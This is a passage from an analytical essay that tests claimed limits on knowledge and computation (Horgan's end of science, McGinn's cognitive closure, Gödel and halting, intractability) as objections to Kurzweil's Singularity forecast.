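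Horgan deserves credit for this, since many physicists at the time were optimistic. At a public event in 1996, the string theorist Edward Witten had predicted that the next 35 years would be among the greatest in theoretical physics. But the Nobel committee rewards theories only after experiments confirm them, and the physicists who predicted the Higgs boson waited 49 years for their prize. Someone who believed in string theory could therefore sensibly have bet on Horgan's side.

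### Fusion, cancer and ageing

Kurzweil could concede everything so far, because his forecast is about technology and *The End of Science* is mostly about science pursued for its own sake. In the Edge summary, Horgan considered some scientists' comparison with chess, whose few simple rules allow a practically endless number of games. Engineers might likewise go on inventing long after physicists have found the last law of nature. Horgan saw "some validity" in this but thought the limits of applied science were becoming visible too, and gave nuclear fusion, cancer and ageing as examples.

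Physicists worked out the basic rules of fusion, the process that powers the stars, in the 1930s. Horgan observed in 1997 that after 50 years of research they still had no fusion power station, and that even optimists expected to need another 50. He called the dream of fusion power "vanishingly faint".

In December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility fired lasers carrying about 2 megajoules of energy at a pellet of fuel, and the pellet released about 3. This was the first controlled fusion reaction to give out more energy than the lasers delivered, and later shots have given out about four times as much. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, about 100 times what the pellet released. ITER, the international reactor that governments agreed in 2006 to build in France, is years behind schedule and is not due to start research until 2034. No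 power station runs on fusion. Horgan was therefore too gloomy about the physics, but he could still be right about how long it will take to build a power station.

His claims about cancer have aged worse. Horgan wrote in 1997 that overall death rates had stayed roughly flat since President Nixon declared a "war on cancer" in 1971, despite more than $30 billion of research. Rates had already begun to fall by then. In 2006 he reported a slight decline since the early 1990s, which he attributed mostly to fewer men smoking. Official US statistics, adjusted for the ageing of the population, show that annual cancer deaths fell by about a third, from about 215 per 100,000 people in 1991 to below 150 by the early 2020s. The drop in smoking explains much of this, but earlier detection and better treatment also contributed.

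Gene therapy has also advanced. In *Science Cult*, a *Newsweek* essay against Kurzweil, Horgan (2009) wrote that not one of hundreds of clinical trials had been an unqualified success. US regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, and in 2023 they approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits the patient's genes. Researchers have not cured cancer in general, and most inherited diseases still have no gene therapy. But both records have improved since Horgan used them to argue that hopes of defeating ageing were absurd.

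Horgan supports his case on ageing with an explanation as well as a record of failure. He argues that natural selection shaped human beings to live long enough to have children and raise them. Ageing therefore has no single cause that doctors could remove, and he describes it as woven into our whole being. This is a good explanation of why bodies wear out, but a weaker reason to think medicine could never repair them. A car also wears out in many places at once, and a mechanic can keep replacing the parts.

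Kurzweil's argument for 2045 doesn't depend on any of these three technologies, although he does hope to live for a very long time. Horgan needs them only as precedents, to show that people can understand the basic science and still fail to build what they want. Fusion is a fair example. It is a reason to distrust predicted dates, including Kurzweil's, but not to think that the technology will never arrive.

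### The neural code

Horgan's objection about the brain is more serious, because it concerns knowledge that Kurzweil said he needed. In the *Newsweek* essay, Horgan accepted that progress in computing had been astounding but argued that other crucial fields had hardly advanced. He wrote that to reverse engineer the brain, neuroscientists would have to decipher the neural code, the rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses from its cells into perceptions, memories and decisions.

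They had no idea what the code was. They could not agree whether the brain represents information mainly in the signals of individual cells, in many cells firing in rhythm, or in larger waves of activity. Horgan saw the results of this ignorance in devices that connect to the nervous system. More than 100,000 people had artificial cochleas, which send sound signals to the auditory nerve. But most of the blind people who had tried artificial retinas saw only bright spots, and paralysed patients could move a computer cursor by thought only slowly and unreliably.

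Three years earlier, Horgan had also reported a reason why the neural code might never be fully deciphered. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told him that the code is unlikely to be as simple and universal as the genetic code, because every brain is unique and keeps changing as it forms new connections. The objection therefore includes the first two things an argument for a limit needs, a specific piece of knowledge that may be out of reach and a reason why.

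But Horgan did not think the code was unknowable. When Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, Horgan (2008) wrote in *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* that he was now "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack it within the next few decades, which would mean by around the 2030s or 2040s. Better brain scanners and implants that exchange signals with thousands of cells had impressed him. Kurzweil was hoping for a detailed understanding of the brain in the 2020s, so on this point they disagreed only about timing.

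Horgan added that the code would probably not explain consciousness to everyone's satisfaction, but that people would accept it if it helped them predict, heal and improve themselves. "If we can control our minds, who cares if we still cannot comprehend them?" he asked. An engineer working towards the Singularity could make the same argument.

Since then, AI researchers have made enormous progress without the neural code, so Kurzweil was right that intelligent algorithms need not come from the brain. The *Newsweek* essay repeated a complaint by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers could not tell cats from dogs. Within a few years they could, because researchers had trained artificial neural networks on many labelled photographs. These networks are loosely modelled on real neurons, but their designers did not need to know how a living brain represents a cat. The same is true of the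 language models that now hold conversations and prove theorems.

Builders of brain implants have also managed without a complete understanding of the neural code. In 2023 two research teams in California enabled paralysed women to communicate at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation or a little less. They did this by training software to recognise which brain signals went with which attempted sounds.

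The neural code may still matter for the merger of people with machines that Kurzweil emphasizes in his 2024 book. Adding to a person's memories or thoughts is much harder than recognizing the words they are trying to say, and may require engineers to know far more about the brain's own rules. Horgan's objection is therefore stronger against merging brains with computers than against intelligent machines.

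### Horgan's later doubts

Horgan defended his thesis with little change for almost 25 years. In 2015 he asked himself whether he took anything back and answered "Hell no". In 2020 he began to study the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and this made him doubt the premise that scientists have an accurate map of reality. Horgan (2023), in *My Doubts about The End of Science*, recalled that he had once called quantum mechanics a firm foundation for particle physics. He now thought physics looked more like a house of cards, since experts cannot agree on what quantum mechanics means, and considered it ripe for a revolution.

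Hossenfelder has also challenged Horgan's thesis. Horgan (2023), in *Sabine Hossenfelder, The End of Science and My Quantum Experiment*, quotes her view that science is nowhere near its end. She expects physicists to solve the quantum measurement problem within one or two decades, because engineers are quickly improving quantum technologies and will sooner or later stumble on something that nobody can explain. In 2010 she had given solving this problem as an example of something merely not yet possible. Horgan agreed that a solution would demolish his thesis.

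By 2026 Horgan was pessimistic again, though for different reasons. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) wrote that his book "wasn't gloomy enough". Applied science now seemed to him to be slowing too, partly because studies reported falling research productivity. He admitted he had not foreseen ChatGPT, but he doubted that AI would lead to genuine scientific breakthroughs and thought it mainly helped researchers produce bad papers faster.

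He made that judgment in February, before AI systems settled Erdős's conjecture about unit distances and produced the Navier–Stokes proof. These results make his doubts about AI less convincing, but they do not refute his thesis about fundamental science, because they are not new laws of nature. He also may not be the best judge of the question. In an interview with Flux (2026), Horgan said that he hates AI, tries to stay away from it and is poorly equipped to argue about it. He is more hopeful about quantum computing, which he thinks could have revolutionary consequences.

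Horgan has also considered what a superintelligent machine could know. The physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch believe that our descendants, in whatever form, can go on discovering new things forever. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) instead imagines a godlike computer at the end of time that tries to find out why anything exists. It fails because there is no answer, and it goes mad. He says that the idea came from a drug trip in 1981 and that he could be wrong.

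Horgan may well be right that no mind can explain why the universe exists. But his story begins by assuming a machine far more intelligent than any human being, which is what a critic of Kurzweil needs to deny. The people who designed all the computers so far didn't need to know why the universe exists, and a computer doesn't need to know this to design a better one.

### What a finished map would leave to do

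Even if Horgan's original thesis is correct and physicists have found all the fundamental laws they will ever find, it counts against the Singularity only if the Singularity needs the missing knowledge, which is the fourth test. The history of computing suggests that it does not. Horgan names the big bang, relativity, quantum theory, evolution, DNA-based genetics and the second law of thermodynamics as science's greatest hits. Scientists had proposed all of them by 1953. Engineers built the first integrated circuits a few years later, and most of the growth in computing that Kurzweil charts has come since then. Engineers achieved that growth by applying quantum mechanics, which physicists had worked out in the 1920s.

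Horgan's thesis also doesn't rule out discovering the principles of intelligence. They concern particular arrangements of matter, such as brains and computers, so by his definition they are not fundamental. The biologist Thomas Eisner made a similar objection at the 1996 event where Witten spoke. Horgan reports that Eisner criticized him for equating science with the search for great universal truths. Biologists also discover facts about only a few species, such as the dances of honeybees, and Eisner expected such discoveries to continue beyond his lifetime.

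Hossenfelder gives a general reason to expect this in a comment below her 2018 review of Horgan's book (Backreaction, *Book review*). She explains that scientists can keep producing new knowledge by studying larger systems and new combinations of known ingredients. Fields such as materials science and bioengineering will therefore flourish whether or not Horgan is right about fundamental laws. The design of intelligent machines seems to be another such field.

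Horgan partly grants that technology can improve without new fundamental discoveries. In 1997 he noted that satellites and better computer models had improved weather forecasts, even though nobody had discovered a new law of the atmosphere. He wrote that such work drifts from science into engineering, where a model either works or does not and its truth is irrelevant. Kurzweil's forecast depends on engineering in this sense, because it requires machines that work.

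The speed of light, another of Horgan's limits, applies to every reasoner, but the fifth test requires a ceiling low enough to matter, and this one has not stopped engineers from making computers enormously faster. The limits of minds that evolved for breeding apply only to human beings. Horgan's *end of science meme infects edge website again* quotes a suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond us because understanding them would take a "post-human intellect". Kurzweil expects such an intellect to exist by 2045. A human limit could still stop people from building the first one, but Horgan's remark about breeding does not show that such a limit exists, because people worked out quantum mechanics without having evolved to do so.

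## Whether the human mind is too limited to understand itself

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argues for a human limit much more fully than Horgan, whose remark about breeding does not identify what human minds cannot know or why. McGinn applies his argument to one question, how a brain produces conscious experience. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he concludes that people will never answer it, although he is sure it has an ordinary scientific answer.

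### Cognitive closure

McGinn starts from the idea that minds, like bodies, are products of evolution, and that different kinds of mind can form different concepts. A monkey, for example, will never form the concept of an electron. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot think about them, so something could be real, and even simple, but still closed to us.

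He then assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he labels P, explains why brains are conscious and kidneys are not. He assumes this because he rejects the alternative, that consciousness is a miracle. In the rest of his argument, he tries to show that none of our ways of forming concepts leads to P.

- Introspection. By attending to our own minds we learn what pain is like, but we never notice how it depends on the brain. Analysing the concept of pain does not help either, just as nobody could discover how life arises from matter by thinking hard about the concept of life.
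- Perception. A surgeon can look into a living brain and see its shape, colour and texture, but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn doubts that seeing more would help. Our senses present things as laid out in space, and he cannot conceive of any arrangement in space that would make it clear why a thing is conscious.
- Inference. Scientists often discover things that they cannot perceive, such as molecules. McGinn replies that they form these concepts by extending what they do perceive, so that a molecule is roughly a very small object. They also introduce a new property only when their data require it. Observations of a brain are physical data, and he thinks physical properties will always be enough to explain them, so brain scientists would never have a reason to introduce P.

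McGinn also thinks humans cannot conceive what it is like for a bat to find its way by listening to echoes. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces these experiences, and nobody could understand the explanation without understanding the experiences. If he is right, we could not understand a general theory even if we could somehow explain human consciousness.

McGinn calls the long record of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and he explains it by arguing that we know about consciousness in one way and about the brain in another, and that neither way gives us a concept of what connects them. Like Wantzel in his proof about ruler and compass, McGinn describes the tools and then works out what they cannot produce. But Wantzel could say exactly which lengths his tools produce, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts that a human mind can form.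 McGinn's step about inference also depends on a rule that he finds plausible but has not proved.

A similar argument failed earlier. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that we could never have a true science of matter because our ideas of it depend on our perceptions. McGinn concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong. Physicists went on to form concepts, such as the quantum state, that are not smaller versions of anything they had seen. This shows that people can extend their concepts further than Locke expected, but it does not refute McGinn, because physicists needed those concepts to explain physical data.

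### Problems and mysteries

McGinn takes his general picture of the mind partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky expects mysteries because the structure that makes a mind good at one task can make it bad at another. Children learn the grammar of their language quickly from patchy evidence, which Chomsky explains by supposing that they are born with strong assumptions about what a language can be like. The same assumptions would mislead a child raised among beings whose language worked differently. A mind without built-in assumptions would not have this weakness, but in Chomsky's view it would achieve nothing by inquiry.

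McGinn applies this to his own subject, suggesting that our talent for understanding matter in motion may steer us away from understanding consciousness.

Chomsky gives a good reason to think that some questions are mysteries, but no way to tell which ones. A critic of Kurzweil needs the principles of intelligence to be among them, and McGinn doesn't count them as mysteries. He thinks people understand action well in terms of beliefs and desires, and are "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language. He considers action and language more advanced products of evolution than consciousness, which he thinks appeared early and exists throughout the animal kingdom.

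It is also unclear whether a machine would share the limit. McGinn calls a question relatively closed if some kinds of mind could answer it and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He says that greater general intelligence would not be enough to find P. A mind that could do so would have to think about brains and consciousness without relying on perception or introspection, in something like the way we think about numbers. McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible. He was a little more hopeful in his 1999 book, *The Mysterious Flame*, where he speculated that genetic engineering might produce people who could understand consciousness.

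### Whether a brain can hold an account of itself

A simpler argument is that the brain is too complex to understand itself. The physicist Emerson Pugh reportedly said that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects, so a brain can never fully explain itself. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in a critique of the Singularity, asserted that information theory makes it impossible for one human mind to fully understand even one other.

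Szabo did not spell out his reasoning, but a counting argument illustrates the idea. Suppose a complete description of a brain's state takes *n* bits, and a brain can store at most *n* bits. A brain that stored a complete description of another brain would have no room for anything else, including thoughts about the description. Compressing the description would help only if the other brain's state contained enough repetition, and most possible states do not.

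This is a reasonable argument against fitting a complete copy in one person's head, but an engineer can work from principles without one. A memory chip that stores eight billion bits consists mostly of one tiny circuit repeated billions of times. Someone who understands that circuit and the wiring around it understands the chip without knowing any of the bits it holds. Hayek himself thought people could explain the principle on which the brain works, though never all the detail.

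A design can even include a complete description of itself. Programs called quines, for example, print their own text exactly. A quine usually stores its main part as a quotation and prints it twice, once as instructions and once as the quotation. So a thing doesn't always have to be more complex than what it describes.

But a copy of a brain may be of little use without an understanding of how the brain works. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. Decades later, neuroscientists still could not predict the worm's behavior from the diagram alone. The diagram is small enough to memorize, or at least to write down in a notebook, so its size was not what stopped them.

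Pugh also treats "we" as a single mind working without written records. Probably no single person understands every part of a modern airliner, but the engineers who build it do as a group.

### The size of the genome

In the 2005 chapter that Alan reprints, Kurzweil disputes the claim that the brain is too complicated to understand. He estimates that the human genome contains only about 30 to 100 million bytes of design information, and he concludes that the brain's design is manageable.

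The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits, for a total of about 750 million bytes. Much of the sequence is repetition, and Kurzweil reaches his lower figure by allowing for this. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells. Recording each in a single byte would take 100 trillion bytes, at least a million times as much as the compressed genome. The genome is therefore too small to list every connection, so it must contain rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience must determine most of the rest.

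The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that a genome is not a blueprint. Genes specify proteins, the proteins interact, and billions of cells affect one another as the brain develops. Someone who had only the sequence would have to work all of that out. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome and was using the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains.

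The length of the genome is an incomplete estimate of the information in the brain's design. A genome works only inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery for reading it. A full description of the design would have to include that machinery and the chemistry it relies on. These additions may not make the total unmanageable, but nobody can calculate the total from the length of the sequence alone.

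A more serious difficulty is that a short design can be very hard to discover or understand. The rules of the board game Go fit on one page, but after more than two thousand years of play, professionals were still learning new openings from computer programs. Kurzweil's figure is good evidence that the brain doesn't contain a hundred trillion separate facts to discover. It doesn't show how long people will take to find the rules, so it answers Pugh better than it answers people who doubt Kurzweil's dates.

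The suggestion that a theory of consciousness could be simple does not answer McGinn, who thinks the obstacle is "not the size of the problem but its type". He agrees that the missing theory is probably simple. He imagines that God's manual for making the world would cover consciousness in an early chapter, well before the harder ones on mammalian reproduction and speech.

### Language, tools and universal explainers

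The philosopher Daniel Dennett was one of McGinn's harshest critics. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of the book in which McGinn developed his argument, Dennett accepted that some things might be beyond human understanding in principle, but thought McGinn had declared consciousness to be one of them without looking at the science. He counted seven uses of "seem" in one two-page stretch, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would dispute. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, likewise complains that McGinn offers an intuition instead of an argument and ignores the disciplines whose limits he wants to define.

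Dennett's main reply was that McGinn considered only the unaided brain. Few people can do long division in their heads, let alone calculus, but we extend our abilities by giving part of the work to tools such as pencil and paper. Computers extend them further, and Dennett thought they had already let people frame hypotheses about the mind that philosophers would once have called inconceivable. McGinn had written that an explanation of consciousness would need concepts at a level between experience and the physical hardware of the brain. Dennett answered that this was an excellent description of software, the level at which cognitive scientists were already working.

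Tools clearly extend what people can understand, so McGinn's argument needs more than a limit on the unaided brain. Whether software is the missing level is less clear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the view that thinking is computation, reviewed the same book for the London Review of Books. He agreed with McGinn that a computational account of the brain does not explain why any of the computing is conscious.

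Dennett also appeals to Chomsky and Fodor's view that human beings can in effect understand an unlimited number of sentences. If so, he asks, why could we not understand the sentences that best state the solution to the problem of consciousness? But we can parse a sentence without understanding it, as someone who has never studied physics can parse "the electron has half-integer spin" without knowing what it means. McGinn could say that the solution contains a word for P, and that nobody could teach us what the word means. Dennett's argument works if we can always build the new concept out of concepts we already have, which is the point in dispute.

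Dennett's stronger point is that the monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, and is "not even a little bit" baffled. We do understand the question about consciousness. Dennett therefore asks for a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely could not understand the answer. McGinn's article had described an imaginary one, a mind whose ideas are all copies of its perceptions. It would wonder at the physical world but never explain it, because it could not form the idea of an atom. Such a creature makes closure conceivable, but without a real case we have little idea how common closure is.

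The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such limit exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that any being could create. He relies partly on the result that a computer with a fairly small set of basic operations can imitate every other computer, if it has enough memory and time. Deutsch takes thinking to be a kind of computation, so he concludes that no alien or machine could have a thought that humans could not, in principle, also have. Such a being could only think faster or remember more, and we can make up for both with machines of our own.

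McGinn would not accept that understanding consists only of running the right program, and even people who do accept it face a further problem. Someone could carry out an alien's program by hand, writing down every step, without any idea what the symbols stand for. The person, rules and paper together might understand what the alien understands without the person understanding it. Deutsch has more to say than this, because he thinks of explaining as a creative act and not as copying steps. But the result about computers does not by itself show that a human being could grasp every explanation. It shows only that a human being could build something that does the same computation, which would be enough for Kurzweil's purposes.

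Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) also separates having a theory from being able to grasp it. They point out that physicists can use quantum mechanics to describe the behaviour of particles accurately, even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. People also had a firm intuitive grasp of the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, and it was false. In their view, McGinn shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying to us, and scientists might still discover, state and test it.

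This is a good answer to McGinn's frequent appeals to bafflement, but a less complete answer to his 1989 article. There he considers and rejects the possibility that we might have the right explanation and still find it mysterious, and his argument about inference concerns how scientists arrive at a concept, whether or not it feels satisfying. Vlerick and Boudry reply more directly that he would have to rule out all possible future science, and that he barely discusses the science of his own day.

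In later work with the physicist Taner Edis, the two philosophers also argue that scientists can keep finding new ways to combine instruments, mathematics, computers and one another's knowledge. Someone who claims that a question is a permanent mystery must therefore show that no combination would help. That is a lot to ask, but McGinn's claim is equally strong, since it is about what people can never do.

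### McGinn's reviews of Kurzweil

McGinn has twice reviewed Kurzweil's books. In January 1999 he discussed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in *The New York Times*, along with books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld. According to Tech Monitor, he criticised all three for relying too much on the Turing test, which he considered an application of behaviourism, the outdated doctrine that psychologists should study only outward behaviour. He also objected that they assumed people could build a conscious machine while knowing almost nothing about how brains produce consciousness, an ignorance that more powerful computers would not remove.

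Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, reports that McGinn also called John Searle's Chinese Room a "devastating" argument. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Moravec replied that such a man might need 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of the notes, so it wouldn't matter that the man lacked it. Kurzweil replies similarly in the chapter that Alan reprints, adding that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

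In 2013 McGinn reviewed *How to Create a Mind*, in which Kurzweil proposes that the neocortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, works by recognising patterns. Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints McGinn's summary of the theory. Kurzweil counts about 300 million pattern recognisers, which all work in basically the same way. Some detect the strokes of a letter, others combine the strokes into an "A", and others combine letters into "APPLE". A recogniser that has registered "APPL" needs less evidence to accept the next letter as an "E". Kurzweil concludes that an engineer who built enough of these recognisers into a machine would create a mind.

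McGinn accused Kurzweil and many neuroscientists of treating parts of the brain as homunculi, or little people. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (Piippo, 2013) quotes his argument that neurons do not literally send signals or process information. In his view, people do these things, and neurons are the electrical and chemical mechanism that makes it possible.

The Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that groups of neurons do recognise and understand things, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn answered that wings enable a bird to fly, but it is the bird that flies. He was willing to call the brain an information processor in the sense that a telephone network is one. In both cases, he said, the description makes sense only because conscious people are involved.

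McGinn may be right about how to use the phrase "processes information", and Kurzweil's remark about English suggests that he would agree about single neurons. But little in Kurzweil's forecast depends on this. A telephone network carries calls whether or not philosophers agree that it processes information, and a machine can recognise faces whatever we call its activity. McGinn's 1999 complaint is more important, because Kurzweil expects machines to be conscious, and McGinn is right that performing well in conversation would not prove that a machine was conscious.

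### What closure would block

If McGinn is right, human beings will never be able to explain how matter produces experience. A critic of the Singularity must also show that engineers need this explanation, which McGinn's argument does not do. Evolution produced conscious brains without understanding anything, so even a conscious machine might not require a theory of consciousness, and a machine that is capable but not conscious seems to require one even less.

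Fodor's 1991 review for the London Review of Books gives a reason to separate reasoning from consciousness. He observed that cognitive scientists had made remarkable progress in explaining how brains reason by ignoring how brains feel. Being alive lets a creature eat and heal, but Fodor could not identify anything that a creature can do only because it is conscious.

McGinn does not think the separation can be complete. According to Fodor, he argues that what a visual experience represents is bound up with what it is like to have it. A full account of how thoughts can be about things would then have to include consciousness, so if consciousness is closed to us, that account would be too. This worried Fodor, who admitted that ignoring consciousness would fail in the long run if the connection turned out to be essential. But he also asked what a "complete" explanation would be, and why researchers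 had got so far without one.

They have made much more progress since, and nobody needed a theory of consciousness to build the AI systems that now prove theorems. A defender of McGinn could still say that some higher ability depends on consciousness, but would have to name the ability and explain why it does.

Cognitive closure is a greater problem for the merger of people with machines that Kurzweil expects. Without a theory of consciousness, surgeons who connected a patient's brain to virtual neurons might be unable to tell whether the patient's experience extended into them, or whether a complete digital copy of the patient would feel anything. The patient could report that everything felt normal, but a copy that felt nothing might give the same report.

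## Limits that hold for every computer, and how far off they are

McGinn's limit, if it exists, applies to human minds and might not apply to others. Mathematicians have proved other limits that hold for every computer, however fast. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used some of them to argue against the idea of a singularity. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that they would then improve themselves exponentially.

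### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. Programmers would like a checker, a program that could read any other program and its input and report whether that program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. The modern form of his proof has three steps.

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
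2. Use it to build a second program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs the checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the checker outputs "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker outputs "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

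The halting problem is undecidable, meaning no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so better hardware cannot help.

People can still settle many individual cases. Turing machines are the simple imaginary computers that Turing used in his proof, and nearly 17 trillion of them have five internal states and two symbols. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of these stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. Machines with six states are much harder to settle because some of them carry out calculations that resemble famous unsolved problems about numbers.

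### Gödel's theorem and the claim that people escape it

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on mathematical proof in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of deduction so exact that a computer could check every step. A system is consistent if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened slightly in 1936, applies to any consistent formal system that contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms that a computer program can list. In every such system, some statement in the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved.

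Gödel constructed such a statement, usually called G, which amounts to "this system does not prove G". A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this theorem separates people from machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

1. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to a computer program. Then everything she can prove is a theorem of some formal system, F.
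2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So she can establish something that F cannot, and her reasoning is not equivalent to F. Since F could be any system, her reasoning is not equivalent to any program.

Penrose concluded that brains use some undiscovered physics that a computer cannot simulate. If he is right, human brains can do something that no computer can, which would be a serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

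Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine that uses F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is the complete set of rules behind her own thinking. Nobody has written those rules down, and she has no proof that they never lead to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege was confident in the axioms of his system of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

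Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about the methods they would accept after careful reflection. He is right that an occasional slip doesn't make someone's settled methods inconsistent. But the mathematician still needs to know that those methods are consistent, and she could be a consistent machine that cannot prove its own consistency.

Kurzweil's simpler reply is that people cannot solve undecidable problems in general either. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, but for well over 250 years nobody could say whether it would ever stop. Kurzweil's reply does not prove that the brain is a kind of computer, but the critic still needs an example of a problem that people can reliably solve and no computer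 can, and nobody has found one.

### Calculations that take too long

A computer can solve an intractable problem in principle, but the number of steps grows too fast with the size of the problem for this to be practical. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the standard example using *n* on/off switches and a list of rules. A typical rule names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. The problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps, which is about 10^30 for 100 switches.

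Doubling the computing power lets this method handle one more switch in the same time. Multiplying the power by a million adds about 20, because 2^20 is just over a million. If the task took *n*² steps instead, a millionfold increase would let the computer handle problems a thousand times larger.

By Kurzweil's own figures, exponential growth in computing helps little here. At 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together, a computer could try every combination of about 111 on-off switches in a year. The computers he expects the world to buy each year by the mid-2040s would together be a billion times as powerful, but they could try every combination of only about 141 switches. The 10^70 calculations per second that he estimates for the solar system would be enough for only about 257.

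The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is too hopeful when he suggests, in his reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), that quantum computers could avoid most such limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, where he published *The Mathocalypse* (2026), carries a permanent notice that quantum computers will not solve hard problems instantly by trying all the solutions in parallel. For a blind search through 2^*n* settings, the best possible quantum method needs about 2^(*n*/2) steps. That would double the number of switches that could be searched from 141 to 282, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

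These figures all assume that the computer has to search blindly, and nobody has proved that it does. Computer scientists generally assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that for some problems a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) A quick method for SAT would provide quick methods for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Since 1999 many researchers have also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that SAT with three switches per rule takes at least 2^(*δn*) steps for some fixed number *δ* above zero.

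This stronger assumption now appears to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had disproved it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

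Even if OpenAI's proof is correct, it makes almost no practical difference. Dias and Lima assumed it was correct and calculated how large a problem must be before the new method is guaranteed to be faster than trying every setting. When there are at most a few rules per switch, the total number of switches and rules must be more than a billion digits long in binary, and nobody could ever write down a problem that large.

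In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as refuted and propose returning to a weaker one from 1990. The weaker hypothesis implies that no method can solve every SAT problem with *n* switches in about 2^(*n*^0.9) steps, and the same holds for any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.9. Even a method that fast would need about 2^501 steps for a thousand switches. The claim that some problems are intractable is therefore less certain than Turing's theorem, and AI systems have probably overturned one widely held belief about it, but the limit on what computers can feasibly solve has hardly changed.

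### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

These results apply to the worst case, the hardest problems of a given size. Many real problems are much easier because they have structure. Dias and Lima give the example of 100 switches that split into two groups of 50, with no rule involving switches from both groups. A computer can solve each group separately, which takes 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100, or more than 500 trillion times fewer.

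Programmers also use heuristics, methods that usually work well but aren't guaranteed to. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams says that SAT is "solved all the time in practice" and that engineers rely on it for verification, although nobody knows how to solve the worst cases much faster than by trying everything. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of points, is intractable in the same sense, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest.

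Protein folding is another example. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is intractable for simplified models of proteins. AlphaFold 2 still succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins that living things make. These proteins have to fold quickly to be useful, so evolution had probably already removed the hardest cases.

### Problems that resist approximation

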